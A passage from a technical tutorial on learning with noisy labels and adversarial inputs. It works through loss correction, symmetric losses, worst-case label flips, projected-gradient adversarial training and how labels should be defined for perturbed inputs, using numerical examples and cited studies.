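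Age looks relevant here only because the salt measurements contain errors. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* lists as a common misperception the belief that such errors can only weaken associations, not create them. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* adds that purely random error in several inputs can bias a linear model in any direction, and that it makes a curved relationship look straighter, as it turned the step above into a ramp.

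### Limits of the equality

The clean separation weakens when the flip rate varies with the input. The altered loss becomes

(1 − η(x))·ℓ(f(x), y) + η(x)·ℓ(f(x), −y),

which depends on x directly as well as through f(x). In the rearrest example, a correct prediction for a reoffender costs 0.1 under the altered 0–1 loss if the person is Black and 0.2 if the person is white. Iacovissi and colleagues accept this as a more general kind of loss. It still doesn't involve the model's predictions at other inputs, so the family of models is untouched, but the analyst now needs an error rate for every input where one or two numbers were enough before.

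The analysis also assumes that the analyst knows the kernel, and it compares whole distributions, ignoring sampling error. Corrupted data alone don't identify the kernel. In the running example, suppose a clerk types −x instead of x in one case out of five and always copies the label correctly. Because x is uniform on an interval centred at zero, the recorded pairs have the same distribution as they do under random label flips, so the analyst could not determine which error occurred from any amount of such data.

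Finally, the kernel is fixed before training begins. That is reasonable for errors made by clerks and faulty instruments, and for random input noise that will occur after training. For such input noise, the equality directly gives the right objective, which is to minimise the average of ℓ(f(x + u), y) over the expected noise, using clean training data. Iacovissi and colleagues also list adversarial noise among their kernels, but a fixed kernel can only describe an attack on one particular model.

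In the running example, the attacker makes the classifier that switches at 0 err in 10% of cases by pushing every input within 0.1 of zero just across it. If that attack is then frozen, so that the same inputs always move to the same places, retraining can reduce the errors. A classifier that switches at −0.01 gets the displaced positives right, because they sit just below zero, and errs only on the displaced negatives, which are 5% of cases. A more flexible classifier could make no errors by predicting +1 just below zero and −1 just above it.

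These gains disappear when the attacker can respond to the classifier. If the classifier switches at −0.01, the attacker can cause errors on positives below 0.09 and negatives above −0.11. Those are 4.5% and 5.5% of cases, so the error rate is 10% again. Training against such an attacker requires finding the worst permitted input for each candidate model, and no single kernel can replace that search.

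## How is label noise corrected, and what does the correction guarantee?

An analyst who knows how often labels flip can undo the flips inside the loss. The goal is a corrected loss ℓ̃ that takes the recorded label and whose average over the flips equals the original loss on the true label. Fix a score s = f(x), and let η₊ and η₋ be the flip rates for true positives and true negatives. Each true label gives one equation:

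(1 − η₊)·ℓ̃(s, +1) + η₊·ℓ̃(s, −1) = ℓ(s, +1)

η₋·ℓ̃(s, +1) + (1 − η₋)·ℓ̃(s, −1) = ℓ(s, −1)

These are two linear equations in two unknowns, and the solution is

ℓ̃(s, +1) = [ (1 − η₋)·ℓ(s, +1) − η₊·ℓ(s, −1) ] / (1 − η₊ − η₋)

ℓ̃(s, −1) = [ (1 − η₊)·ℓ(s, −1) − η₋·ℓ(s, +1) ] / (1 − η₊ − η₋).

Natarajan and colleagues published this correction in 2013. The derivation does not depend on the inputs or the model, so for any fixed f, the expected corrected loss on noisy data equals the clean risk.

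The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−ys)), which is cross-entropy written for a score s and label y, provides a numerical check. At s = 2 it is 0.127 if the true label is +1 and 2.127 if it is −1. With both flip rates at 0.2, the corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.127 − 0.2 × 2.127)/0.6 ≈ −0.54 for a recorded +1 and (0.8 × 2.127 − 0.2 × 0.127)/0.6 ≈ 2.79 for a recorded −1. A true +1 is recorded correctly with probability 0.8, so its average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 ≈ 0.127, which matches the clean loss.

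The correction also repairs the clinic that mislabels 60% of true positives and 10% of true negatives, where minimising the ordinary 0–1 loss produced a classifier that predicts "negative" for everyone. The corrected 0–1 losses are:

| | Recorded positive | Recorded negative |
|---|---|---|
| Predict positive | −2 | 4/3 |
| Predict negative | 3 | −1/3 |

For a true positive, the average corrected loss is 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 4/3 = 0 for predicting "positive" and 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1/3 = 1 for predicting "negative". For a true negative, it is likewise 0 for the correct prediction and 1 for the wrong one.

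Van Rooyen and Williamson extend the method to any corruption whose table of probabilities has a linear inverse. That covers missing labels and labels that list several candidates, except in a few degenerate cases. For example, with three categories and flips spread evenly over the two wrong ones, the inverse exists unless the total flip rate is exactly two thirds. At that rate, all three recorded labels are equally likely whatever the true label is.

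### What the correction costs

A negative loss looks odd but does no harm on average. The trouble starts when a flexible model trains on a finite sample. For the logistic loss with equal flip rates, the correction simplifies to

ℓ̃(s, ỹ) = ℓ(s, ỹ) − (η/(1 − 2η))·ỹs,

which at η = 0.2 subtracts a third of ỹs. Compare two models that both give scores of a large size S. One follows the true rule, so it agrees with about 80% of the recorded labels at a loss near −S/3 each, and disagrees with 20% at a loss near 4S/3 each. These cancel, and the average is about 0. The other model memorises every recorded label, so its average is −S/3, which falls without limit as S grows. Training would pick the memoriser. The exact equality with the clean risk holds for a model fixed in advance, and the memoriser depends on the very flips that the correction averages over.

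The second cost is variance. Subtracting one corrected loss from the other shows that the gap between them is the original gap divided by 1 − η₊ − η₋. With equal rates, the flips alone therefore add a variance of

η(1 − η)·(ℓ(s, +1) − ℓ(s, −1))² / (1 − 2η)².

At s = 2 and η = 0.2, the corrected loss has a mean of only 0.127 but a standard deviation of 1.33. At η = 0.4, the standard deviation is 4.9.

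The same factor governs how much data a learner needs. For random flips, averaging the altered 0–1 loss derived earlier over all cases gives

noisy error = η + (1 − 2η)·(clean error).

Diochnos uses this identity to prove a theorem of Angluin and Laird for a finite family of classifiers that contains the true rule. The true rule disagrees with a share η of the recorded labels, and any classifier with clean error τ or more disagrees with at least η + τ(1 − 2η). To tell them apart, the learner must estimate every disagreement rate to within half the gap, τ(1 − 2η)/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, it does so with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples is at least

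2·ln(2N/δ) / (τ²(1 − 2η)²),

where N is the number of classifiers. For a thousand classifiers, a target error of 10% and δ = 0.05, that is about 5,900 examples at η = 0.2 and about 53,000 at η = 0.4.

Van Rooyen and Williamson's error bound implies that a data buyer should start with the source for which the price times the square of the largest corrected loss is lowest. For the 0–1 loss and equal flip rates, the largest corrected loss is (1 − η)/(1 − 2η). A clean label is then worth up to 1.8 times the price of one with a 20% flip rate, and up to nine times the price of one with a 40% rate. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid some penalty for noise. When Le Cam's method, a standard technique, gives a lower bound on the error achievable with n clean examples, the bound for n noisy examples is at least as high as the one for (1 − η₊ − η₋)·n clean examples.

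### Finding the flip rates

The correction needs η₊ and η₋, which the analyst rarely knows. With random flips, the identity above gives an estimate. If the family contains the true rule, the lowest achievable disagreement rate is η, so Diochnos estimates the noise rate as the disagreement rate of the classifier that agrees best with the data. In the running example, the best threshold disagrees with 20% of the labels. The estimate is too high if the family lacks the true rule. For example, if the best available classifier has a clean error of 5%, it disagrees with 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 23% of the labels. The estimate is too low if the model has memorised the sample, because it then agrees with every label, so the analyst should measure disagreement on examples not used in training.

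Unequal rates need more. If p(x) is the probability that the true label is +1, the recorded label is +1 with probability

η₋ + (1 − η₊ − η₋)·p(x).

In the clinic, the probability of a positive label ranges from 0.1 for patients who certainly don't have the disease to 0.4 for patients who certainly do. Patrini and colleagues estimate the noise rates by searching for such clear-cut cases, called anchor points. If the patient most likely to have the disease has only a 90% chance of having it, that patient's probability of a positive label is 0.37 instead of 0.4, and the analyst concludes that the clinic mislabels 63% of positives instead of 60%.

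The clinic can also use the formula to correct for label noise after training. It trains on its noisy labels in the ordinary way, then predicts "positive" whenever the model's probability of a recorded positive is above 0.25, the formula's value at p(x) = 1/2. Novello and Tonello (2025), in *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization*, propose this approach and compare it with correcting the training objective. On a breast cancer dataset with known flip rates of 10% in one class and 30% in the other, accuracy was 92.1% without correction, 95.6% with either correction and 98.2% with clean labels. The dataset has only 569 cases, so the gain was measured on few test examples. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, they used a custom noise matrix and tried correction after training with three versions of their loss. At high noise, it raised accuracy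 by 0.6 to 1.0 points. At low noise, it raised accuracy by 0.2 points for one version and lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4 for the other two.

Forward correction avoids negative losses by converting the model's prediction into a prediction of the recorded label before computing cross-entropy. In the clinic example, a predicted 90% chance of disease becomes a 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 37% chance of a recorded positive. Novello and Tonello list its accuracy on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators. With the worst set of annotations, it reached 79.8%, against 77.7% for plain cross-entropy. With 80% synthetic noise, it did worse than cross-entropy, 54.6% against 59.3%.

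### Losses that need no rates

Some losses make the correction unnecessary. A binary loss is symmetric if ℓ(s, +1) + ℓ(s, −1) is the same constant C for every score. Replacing ℓ(s, −y) by C − ℓ(s, y), the expected loss under random flips becomes

(1 − η)·ℓ(s, y) + η·(C − ℓ(s, y)) = ηC + (1 − 2η)·ℓ(s, y).

This is the noisy-error identity with a general loss in place of the 0–1 loss, which is itself symmetric with C = 1. Label flips rescale the expected loss and add a constant, so the best model for the noisy data is also the best model for the clean data as long as the scale factor is positive. With K classes and flips spread evenly over the wrong ones, the scale factor is 1 − ηK/(K − 1). It is positive when η < (K − 1)/K, because the true label is then still the most common one. For ten classes, this allows any noise rate below 90%.

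The 0–1 loss is hard to minimise directly because small changes in the model usually leave it unchanged. The mean absolute error is smooth and symmetric, but networks trained with it learn slowly. For classification it equals 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. The gradient that raises the recorded class's score has size 1 − p under cross-entropy and p(1 − p) under the mean absolute error. At p = 0.01, these are 0.99 and about 0.01. A small gradient helps when the label is wrong, but a new network with 100 classes gives every label a probability of about 0.01, so it also learns little from correct labels. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) reports that on CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, training on clean labels reached 16.7% accuracy with the mean absolute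 error and 77.3% with cross-entropy.

A convex loss would be easier to minimise, but a symmetric convex loss must be linear. Symmetry makes it equal to a constant minus another convex function, so it is also concave. In the binary case the only such loss, up to scaling, is the unhinged loss, 1 − ys. Lemire Paquin and colleagues extend this result to many classes, assuming that the loss treats all classes alike and doesn't rise with the score of the labelled class. Their multi-class version is the cross-entropy minus its average over all possible labels. The term ỹs in the corrected logistic loss above is the unhinged loss apart from its sign and a constant, and its weight, η/(1 − 2η), grows without limit as η approaches one half. Like the corrected loss, the unhinged loss has no lower bound, so Lemire Paquin and colleagues normalise the scores to keep them bounded.

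A symmetric loss does not remove the need for noise rates when the noise differs between classes. The 0–1 loss is symmetric, and in the clinic it still led to a prediction of "negative" for everyone. Guarantees for class-dependent noise exist, but Lemire Paquin and colleagues note that they require some classifier to have zero risk on clean data. The guarantees also require the true label to remain the most common one within each class, and a clinic that mislabels 60% of its positives does not meet this condition.

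Researchers disagree about whether cross-entropy is robust to label noise. Several papers concluded that it isn't, because it isn't symmetric. Novello and Tonello object that symmetry is sufficient but not necessary. They prove that a network at the optimum of the expected cross-entropy predicts the same classes with or without evenly spread noise, because the true label is still the most probable recorded label at every input. Their theorem is correct but, like the theorem for symmetric losses, it covers only the optimum under unlimited data. A real network trains on a finite sample and can memorise it. In published tests on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels flipped, cross-entropy loses about 10 to 32 points of accuracy.

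### When wrong labels help

For losses that aren't symmetric, the effect of the flips has a useful reading. Flipping a label with probability η has the same effect as replacing it with a coin toss with probability 2η. The expected loss is therefore

(1 − 2η)·[ ℓ(s, y) + λ·(ℓ(s, +1) + ℓ(s, −1))/2 ], with λ = 2η/(1 − 2η).

The added term is the loss on a random label. For the logistic loss it is 0.69 at a score of 0, 1.13 at 2 and 5.0 at 10, so it penalises confidence, justified or not. This is a form of regularisation, a standard way to prevent overfitting. For a symmetric loss the term is constant and has no effect.

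Lee and Barber (2021), in *Binary classification with corrupted labels*, ask when this accidental penalty is worth having. They study linear classifiers, for which it acts much like a penalty on the size of the weights. If a line separates the two classes in the sample perfectly, the logistic loss has no minimiser, because doubling the weights always lowers it. A few flipped labels fix that. For n examples with d features, their bound on the excess loss is a constant times

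√η + √(d·log n / n) / √η.

The √η term is the bias from the penalty, and the other term is sampling error, which the penalty reduces. The sum is smallest when η is about √(d·log n / n), so the best flip rate shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows.

In their simulation with 50 features, they flipped between 0% and 20% of the labels and averaged the results over 100 trials. A small flip rate substantially reduced the logistic loss on test data with 400 examples, but gave no noticeable gain with 2,000. They leave open whether the error rate improves too. Adding the penalty directly when training on clean labels has the same expected effect without the extra randomness. The result matters more as a warning about correction, which adds variance and removes a penalty that a small sample may need.

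### Wrong labels in the test set

The noisy-error identity also applies to evaluation. If test labels flip at random with rate η, a classifier's measured accuracy is η + (1 − 2η) × its true accuracy. With η = 0.05, a perfect classifier has a measured accuracy of 95%, and two classifiers with true accuracies of 98% and 96% have measured accuracies of 93.2% and 91.4%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks to 1 − 2η times its true size, so detecting it takes more test cases. An analyst who knows η can invert the identity to recover the true error. For example, a measured error of 23% at η = 0.2 means a true error of (0.23 − 0.2)/0.6 = 5%.

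If a classifier scores clearly above 1 − η on such a test set, that is a sign that the flips aren't random. The classifier must be predicting some of the mistakes, which it can do when the same annotators or software made similar mistakes in the training labels.

With uneven noise, even the ranking of classifiers can be wrong. Suppose half of the clinic's patients have the disease, and the clinic tests classifiers against its own records. A perfect classifier disagrees with the records for 60% of the patients who have the disease and 10% of those who don't, so its measured accuracy is 65%. A classifier that predicts "negative" for everyone disagrees only with the recorded positives, which are 40% of the patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, so its measured accuracy is 75%.

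### When someone chooses which labels to flip

All of these results assume that label errors occur at fixed rates. An adversary who can choose which labels to flip, up to a fraction η of them, can force any learner to have a clean error of at least η, no matter how much data the learner has.

The proof uses two labelling rules, A and B, that disagree on a region D containing a share 2η of the inputs. Whichever rule is true, the adversary tosses a fair coin for each input in D and flips the label on heads, which changes a share η of all labels. Recorded labels outside D then fit both rules, and recorded labels inside D are equally likely to match either rule. The learner's data therefore has the same distribution in both cases, so its choice of classifier cannot depend on which rule is true. Any prediction at an input in D is wrong under A or under B, so the classifier's errors under the two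 rules add up to at least 2η, and at least one of them is η or more.

In the running example with η = 0.2, suppose rule A switches from −1 to +1 at 0 and rule B switches at 0.8, so they disagree on a region D containing 40% of the inputs. Random flips would leave four in five labels correct everywhere in D, but an adversary who can choose which labels to flip can put all the flips in D and make half the labels there wrong. A and B then each disagree with exactly 20% of the recorded labels, the same rate as the true rule under random flips, so loss correction with η = 0.2 cannot distinguish them. A learner who chooses a threshold of 0.4 errs on 20% of inputs whichever rule is true, while one who chooses 0 errs on none if A is true and 40% if B is true.

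Caramanis and Mannor, in *Learning in the Limit with Adversarial Disturbances*, study this setting with unlimited data and show that the error can reach 2η, where η is the share of labels the adversary can flip. The error can't exceed 2η if the learner picks any rule in the family that disagrees with at most a share η of the recorded labels, because the true rule also disagrees with at most that share. The error can come close to 2η when the learner must choose a rule from the family. Suppose inputs fall into 20 equal groups, each rule marks exactly one group positive, and η = 0.05. The adversary flips the labels of the positive group, so every recorded label is negative. The learner can only guess which group is positive, and a wrong guess mislabels two groups, the one it marks and the one it misses, so the average error is 9.5%. A learner free to answer "negative everywhere" would have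 an error of 5%.

They also compare this adversary with one that can move inputs too. In their example, inputs are uniform from −5 to 5, and the two candidate rules disagree only on the 10% of inputs between 0 and 1. If the adversary can flip 10% of the labels, the best learner picks each rule half the time and has an expected error of 5%. If the adversary can also move inputs, the learner no longer knows how many inputs truly lie between 0 and 1, and its expected error rises to 6.7%.

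The same trick explains Kearns and Li's result that, when an adversary can rewrite whole examples, a corruption rate of about 9% rules out a guaranteed error below 10%. In Diochnos's version of the proof, 90% of the clean inputs are at a point u, where two candidate rules agree, and 10% are at a point v, where they disagree. The adversary replaces one example in eleven with v and the wrong label. Clean copies of v make up 10% of the remaining ten elevenths, which is also one in eleven of all examples. The learner therefore sees v with both labels equally often and can't tell which rule is correct, and choosing the wrong one gives an error of 10%.

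### Experiments on synthetic and human label noise

Real label errors are neither evenly random nor chosen to do harm, so the practical value of robust losses has to be tested. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) compares 17 losses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training on corrupted labels, measuring accuracy on clean ones, and averaging three runs of each. The table shows cross-entropy, generalised cross-entropy (a compromise between cross-entropy and the mean absolute error) and BQF, one of the paper's two new losses, which also compares the recorded class with each of the other classes in turn. All noise rates are at or near 40%. Symmetric noise spreads errors evenly over the wrong classes, and asymmetric noise mislabels a class as a particular other class.

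| Training labels | CIFAR-10: cross-entropy | CIFAR-10: generalised | CIFAR-10: BQF | CIFAR-100: cross-entropy | CIFAR-100: generalised | CIFAR-100: BQF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.4 | 89.3 | 91.6 | 71.4 | 64.6 | 71.5 |
| Symmetric | 58.1 | 82.3 | 87.6 | 40.0 | 57.5 | 64.6 |
| Asymmetric | 73.6 | 72.8 | 81.1 | 41.8 | 41.9 | 60.3 |
| Instance-dependent | 57.9 | 79.9 | 86.7 | 41.9 | 58.0 | 64.1 |
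| Human (worst set for CIFAR-10) | 61.8 | 75.3 | 81.8 | 49.7 | 51.6 | 59.8 |

Robust losses recover much of the accuracy lost to symmetric noise. Generalised cross-entropy gives almost no gain under asymmetric noise, as expected from the theory, and a smaller gain on human labels than on symmetric noise.

Many of these losses still overfit late in training. Hu and Ma tracked generalised cross-entropy and another robust loss on CIFAR-100 and found that accuracy rose quickly at first, then levelled off or fell in several noise settings. They argue that the correctly labelled majority steers the network early on, but the network later has enough capacity to fit the wrong labels individually. A theorem about the minimiser of an expected loss doesn't rule out this overfitting.

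The schedule for the learning rate, the size of each training step, can matter more than the loss. Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 with two schedules. One shrinks the rate gradually throughout training, and the other keeps it constant and then cuts it to a tenth for the last 5%. With 40% asymmetric noise, the unhinged loss scored lower than cross-entropy under the gradual schedule (42.6% versus 45.5%) but much higher under the late cut (64.8% versus 49.1%).

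Baselines also vary between papers. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, Hu and Ma report 58.1% accuracy for cross-entropy, Lemire Paquin and colleagues report 69.7%, and Novello and Tonello report 82.7%. The first two papers used the same kind of eight-layer network, but Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned the weight penalty separately for every loss. Novello and Tonello used a larger network. These differences are bigger than most gaps between robust losses, so a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one loss is better.

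On human labels, methods that do more than change the loss score much higher than those that only change it. ProMix selects examples that are probably clean and trains on them with an elaborate procedure. Novello and Tonello report that it reaches 96.3% on the worst CIFAR-10N labels, where plain cross-entropy reaches 77.7%. Replacing ProMix's loss with one of their robust losses gave 96.4%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from the choice of examples and the training procedure, which fits the min-min idea of preferring the most plausible version of the data.

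Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization*, report a still simpler baseline that fits only a linear classifier to the outputs of a frozen network pretrained on other images. Without modelling the noise, it reaches 95.7% accuracy on the same worst set of human labels and 83.2% on CIFAR-100N. A linear classifier on fixed features has limited capacity to memorise individual wrong labels. The method needs good pretrained features, which may not exist for unusual data. Shi and colleagues also tabulate what each of twelve methods requires. The requirements include a known transition matrix, a small clean subset, a second network and an external language model.

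Their own addition needs none of these. For each example, it computes a margin, the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other label. It gives little weight to the examples with the lowest margins in the current batch and trains the model to widen the margin on the rest. On CIFAR-100 with 20% noise, more than 78% of the examples it down-weighted in the later stages were mislabelled, so fewer than 22% were correctly labelled. Added to four standard losses on three datasets with 20% noise, it raised accuracy by 1.6 points on average. It also raised the frozen-feature baseline from 95.7% to 97.2% on the worst CIFAR-10N labels.

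Shi and colleagues prove an error bound that holds for arbitrary label noise. The bound includes a term that measures the distance between the noisy and clean label distributions and does not shrink with more data. Because of the lower bound for adversarial flips, no method could remove such a term without assuming something about the noise.

### The guarantee stops at unaltered inputs

If the noise rates are known, there is enough data, and the family of classifiers isn't rich enough to memorise the sample, loss correction produces a classifier whose clean risk is close to the lowest in the family. Clean risk doesn't measure how the classifier performs on inputs an attacker would choose.

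In the running example, a classifier can have almost the same noisy error as the true rule and be much less robust to input perturbation. Suppose a classifier follows the true rule, the sign of x, but reverses it on ten intervals of width 0.0002, centred at −0.9, −0.7, …, 0.9. It errs on one input in a thousand. Its noisy error at η = 0.2 is 20.06%, against 20% for the true rule, and several thousand labels are too few to distinguish the two reliably. But every input lies within 0.1 of one of the intervals, so an attacker with a limit of ε = 0.1 can make the altered classifier err on every input. The same attacker succeeds on only 10% of inputs against the true rule.

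## What does an adversarial-input objective assume and guarantee?

The ten reversed intervals barely affect clean risk, so an objective must include the attack to rule out such a classifier. The usual min-max objective minimises the adversarial risk, R_adv(f), over models f. The outer minimisation is ordinary training. The inner maximisation over permitted inputs is the addition, and it has an exact solution for a linear classifier.

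### The worst input for a linear classifier

Let the score be w·x, with one weight for each feature. The margin y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is right and grows with confidence. An attacker who adds δ to the input changes the margin by y(w·δ).

Suppose each feature can change by at most ε. Then y(w·δ) can't be lower than −ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), and the attacker reaches this value by moving every feature the full distance ε in whichever direction hurts. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of δ instead, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives −ε times the Euclidean length of w. For any norm, the smallest possible margin is

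y(w·x) − ε‖w‖\*,

where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm, meaning the largest value of w·δ over all δ of length one. The dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute values, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. The usual classification losses never rise as the margin grows, so the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss at the reduced margin.

For example, if w = (2, −1), x = (0.5, 0.3) and y = +1, the margin is 0.7 and the logistic loss is 0.40. An attacker who can change each feature by at most ε = 0.1 moves x to (0.4, 0.4). This lowers the margin by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, to 0.4, and raises the loss to 0.51. Under a Euclidean limit of 0.1, the margin falls by at most 0.1 × √5 ≈ 0.22.

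Small changes add up when there are many features. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If every weight has size 0.01 and the attacker changes each number by 8/255, about 3% of its range, the margin falls by 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the margin by only 0.017.

The reduction ε‖w‖\* depends on the whole model, as the effect of random input noise did. The same norm also appears as a penalty in DRO based on transport distance.

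### Adversarial training

A neural network has no such formula, so adversarial training searches for a bad input instead. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe the standard search, projected gradient descent:

1. Start at a random point in the allowed region around x.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each pixel, and move every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
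3. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then update the network's weights using the final input x′ and the original label y.

With ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the search takes ten steps of 2/255, enough for a pixel to cross its whole permitted range. A training iteration with this search takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

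For a linear classifier, these steps lead directly to the worst input because the sign of each gradient component never changes. For a network, the search finds a bad input but not necessarily the worst one. It could easily miss the reversed intervals in the altered classifier, since the loss can be flat everywhere outside them.

### The guarantee

Let A be any rule for altering inputs that moves each one by at most ε. In every case the loss at A(x) is at most the maximum over the permitted inputs, and averaging over cases gives

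E[ ℓ(f(A(x)), y) ] ≤ R_adv(f).

The bound covers an attacker who knows the model and the true label, as well as random noise within the limit. Unlike loss correction, which requires the flip rates, it requires no knowledge of how the attacker chooses x′. It does assume that the distance limit holds and that the original cases come from the same process as before. A network trained against small changes to each pixel has no guarantee if someone rotates the image.

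The bound also holds only for the true maximum. If a search misses the worst perturbation, the estimated risk is too low. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, recall that many defences failed once researchers tried other attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore report accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, which tends to be about a percentage point lower than accuracy under a 40-step gradient search. Some training methods instead minimise an upper bound on the maximum. These methods give a guarantee, but Suggala and colleagues note that they are efficient only for small networks.

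Even with good attacks and a lot of training compute, the achieved risk is far from zero. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, three points above the previous record, by training on 300 million synthetic images. The best accuracy on unaltered images was about 100%. They extrapolated from models of many sizes and predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% regardless of training compute. They attribute the remaining 10% largely to the labels.

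### Which label is correct after the input moves?

The objective penalises every answer other than y throughout the region around x. This is right only if y is the true label of x and of every other input in the region.

A recorded label may be wrong from the start. In the running example, the pair (0.37, −1) trains the model to predict −1 everywhere from 0.27 to 0.47, and such pairs may make a model easier to attack. A correct label can also become wrong when the attacker moves the input. The input 0.05 has the label +1, and the attacker can move it anywhere from −0.05 to 0.15. Below zero, the true label is −1, but the objective counts a prediction of −1 there as a mistake.

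Diochnos and colleagues classify definitions of a successful attack by what they compare the prediction at x′ with:

- **Prediction change:** the model's own prediction at x.
- **Corrupted instance:** the true label of x. This is the definition behind the min-max objective.
- **Error region:** the true label of x′.

Suggala and colleagues propose a stricter definition that uses a base classifier g, such as human judgement, as the reference. A change from x to x′ is adversarial only if the model agrees with g at x, g gives x and x′ the same label, and the model gives x′ a different one. Their adversarial risk is the share of cases in which such a change exists. This excludes ordinary mistakes, so Suggala and colleagues add the adversarial risk, weighted by λ, to the clean risk. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also requires the true label to stay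 the same, but treats an ordinary mistake as an adversarial change of size zero.

The table applies these definitions to three classifiers in the running example, with ε = 0.1 and the true rule as g.

| | Switches at 0 (the true rule) | Switches at 0.05 | Always predicts +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean risk | 0% | 2.5% | 50% |
| Prediction change | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Corrupted instance | 10% | 10% | 50% |
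| Error region | 0% | 12.5% | 55% |
| Suggala and colleagues | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The true rule's adversarial risk is 0.1, as found earlier, if we keep the original label, and 0 if the label follows the moved input, since the true rule is right everywhere. Prediction change, shown in the last column, is not useful on its own because a classifier that ignores its input never changes its prediction.

If we keep the original label, no classifier can do better than 10%. To be safe on a positive input, a classifier must answer +1 everywhere within 0.1 of it, and to be safe on a negative input it must answer −1 everywhere within 0.1. These two regions can't overlap, so safe positive and safe negative inputs are at least 0.2 apart. The strip between them holds at least a tenth of all inputs. (A classifier with no safe inputs in one of the classes fails on at least half.)

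The right definition depends on what the attacker changes. Suppose x is a company's profit and the label records whether it made money. If someone falsifies the accounts by up to 0.1, the correct label still depends on the real profit, so the 10% risk is real and no classifier can avoid it. If the company actually earns a little more, its correct label may change, and the true rule makes no mistakes.

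The choice of definition often matters less in practice. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, note that the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions are equivalent if small changes preserve the true label. The prediction-change definition is also equivalent if the model classifies the unaltered inputs correctly as well. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, explains that the corrupted-instance definition is the practical choice because the true class is usually unavailable outside the training set, so nobody can calculate the error-region risk.

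Image researchers commonly assume that a change of 8/255 per pixel never alters the class a person sees. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this in a small human study, using attacked CIFAR-10 images that fooled their best model. They estimate that the original label no longer suits about 10% of attacked test images, which matches the predicted ceiling of 90%. On CIFAR-100, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an altered image of a house that the model and human observers overwhelmingly classified as a road. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, which would make the assumption less accurate as models become more robust.

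Evaluators can check the labels of altered images. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions about text and images, does this for common image perturbations. Counting attacks as successful only if they passed the label checks lowered the measured success rate for every dataset and model.

### Accuracy against robustness

Keeping the original label can also create a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Suppose we minimise the clean risk plus λ times the increase in risk that the attacker causes, with λ = 2. The true rule has a clean risk of 0 and an adversarial risk of 10%, so its objective value is 0 + 2 × 10% = 20%. A classifier that switches at 0.1 has a clean risk of 5% and an adversarial risk of 10%, so its value is 5% + 2 × 5% = 15%. Minimising the objective therefore selects this classifier over the true rule, even though it is less accurate on unaltered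 inputs.

Under the definition of Suggala and colleagues, the true rule scores 0 and the other classifier scores 15%. They prove more generally that every minimiser of the objective is Bayes optimal (has the lowest possible clean risk) if g is Bayes optimal and training can choose any function. Under the 0–1 loss, this follows because f = g has the lowest clean risk and zero adversarial risk. It therefore minimises both terms, and any other minimiser must also reach the lowest clean risk.

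The usual definition gives the same result under a margin condition, which requires that the best label never changes within ε of any input that occurs. In the running example, the condition would hold if no inputs lay within 0.1 of zero.

Ordinary training is still not enough, because even if the best rule is unique, ordinary training finds it in principle only with unlimited data. The classifier with ten reversed intervals has a clean risk of 0.1% but an adversarial risk of 99.9% under this definition, because nearly every input has a reversed interval within reach on its own side of zero. Suggala and colleagues also conclude that adversarial training is still necessary. The harder problem for their definition is choosing g. A person can't judge millions of altered images during training, and if g is not Bayes optimal, the conflict returns.

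### Copied labels as label noise

Adversarial training perturbs the input at every step but keeps the original label. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that this produces label noise even when every original label is right. The attack moves an image towards inputs that are more ambiguous or belong to another class, so the true label probabilities change while the recorded label stays the same.

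They measure the mismatch by total variation distance and prove that, apart from sampling error, the share of wrong labels is at least

(ε/2)·(1 − q)·σ_m/L − (ε²/4)·σ_M.

Here q is the average probability of the recorded label on unaltered inputs, L limits how fast that probability changes with the input, and σ_m and σ_M are bounds on its curvature. For small ε, the noise grows with the size of the attack and falls as the data become less ambiguous. The theorem assumes the attack uses the true probabilities, although a second version covers attacks on a trained model. The theorem also makes the strong assumption that σ_m is positive, meaning the probability curves upwards in every direction.

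The bound is uninformative when labels are certain, because q is then 1. Labels are certain in the running example, but there is still a mismatch. An attacker facing the true rule moves 10% of the inputs across zero, and each keeps its original label, which is wrong at its new position.

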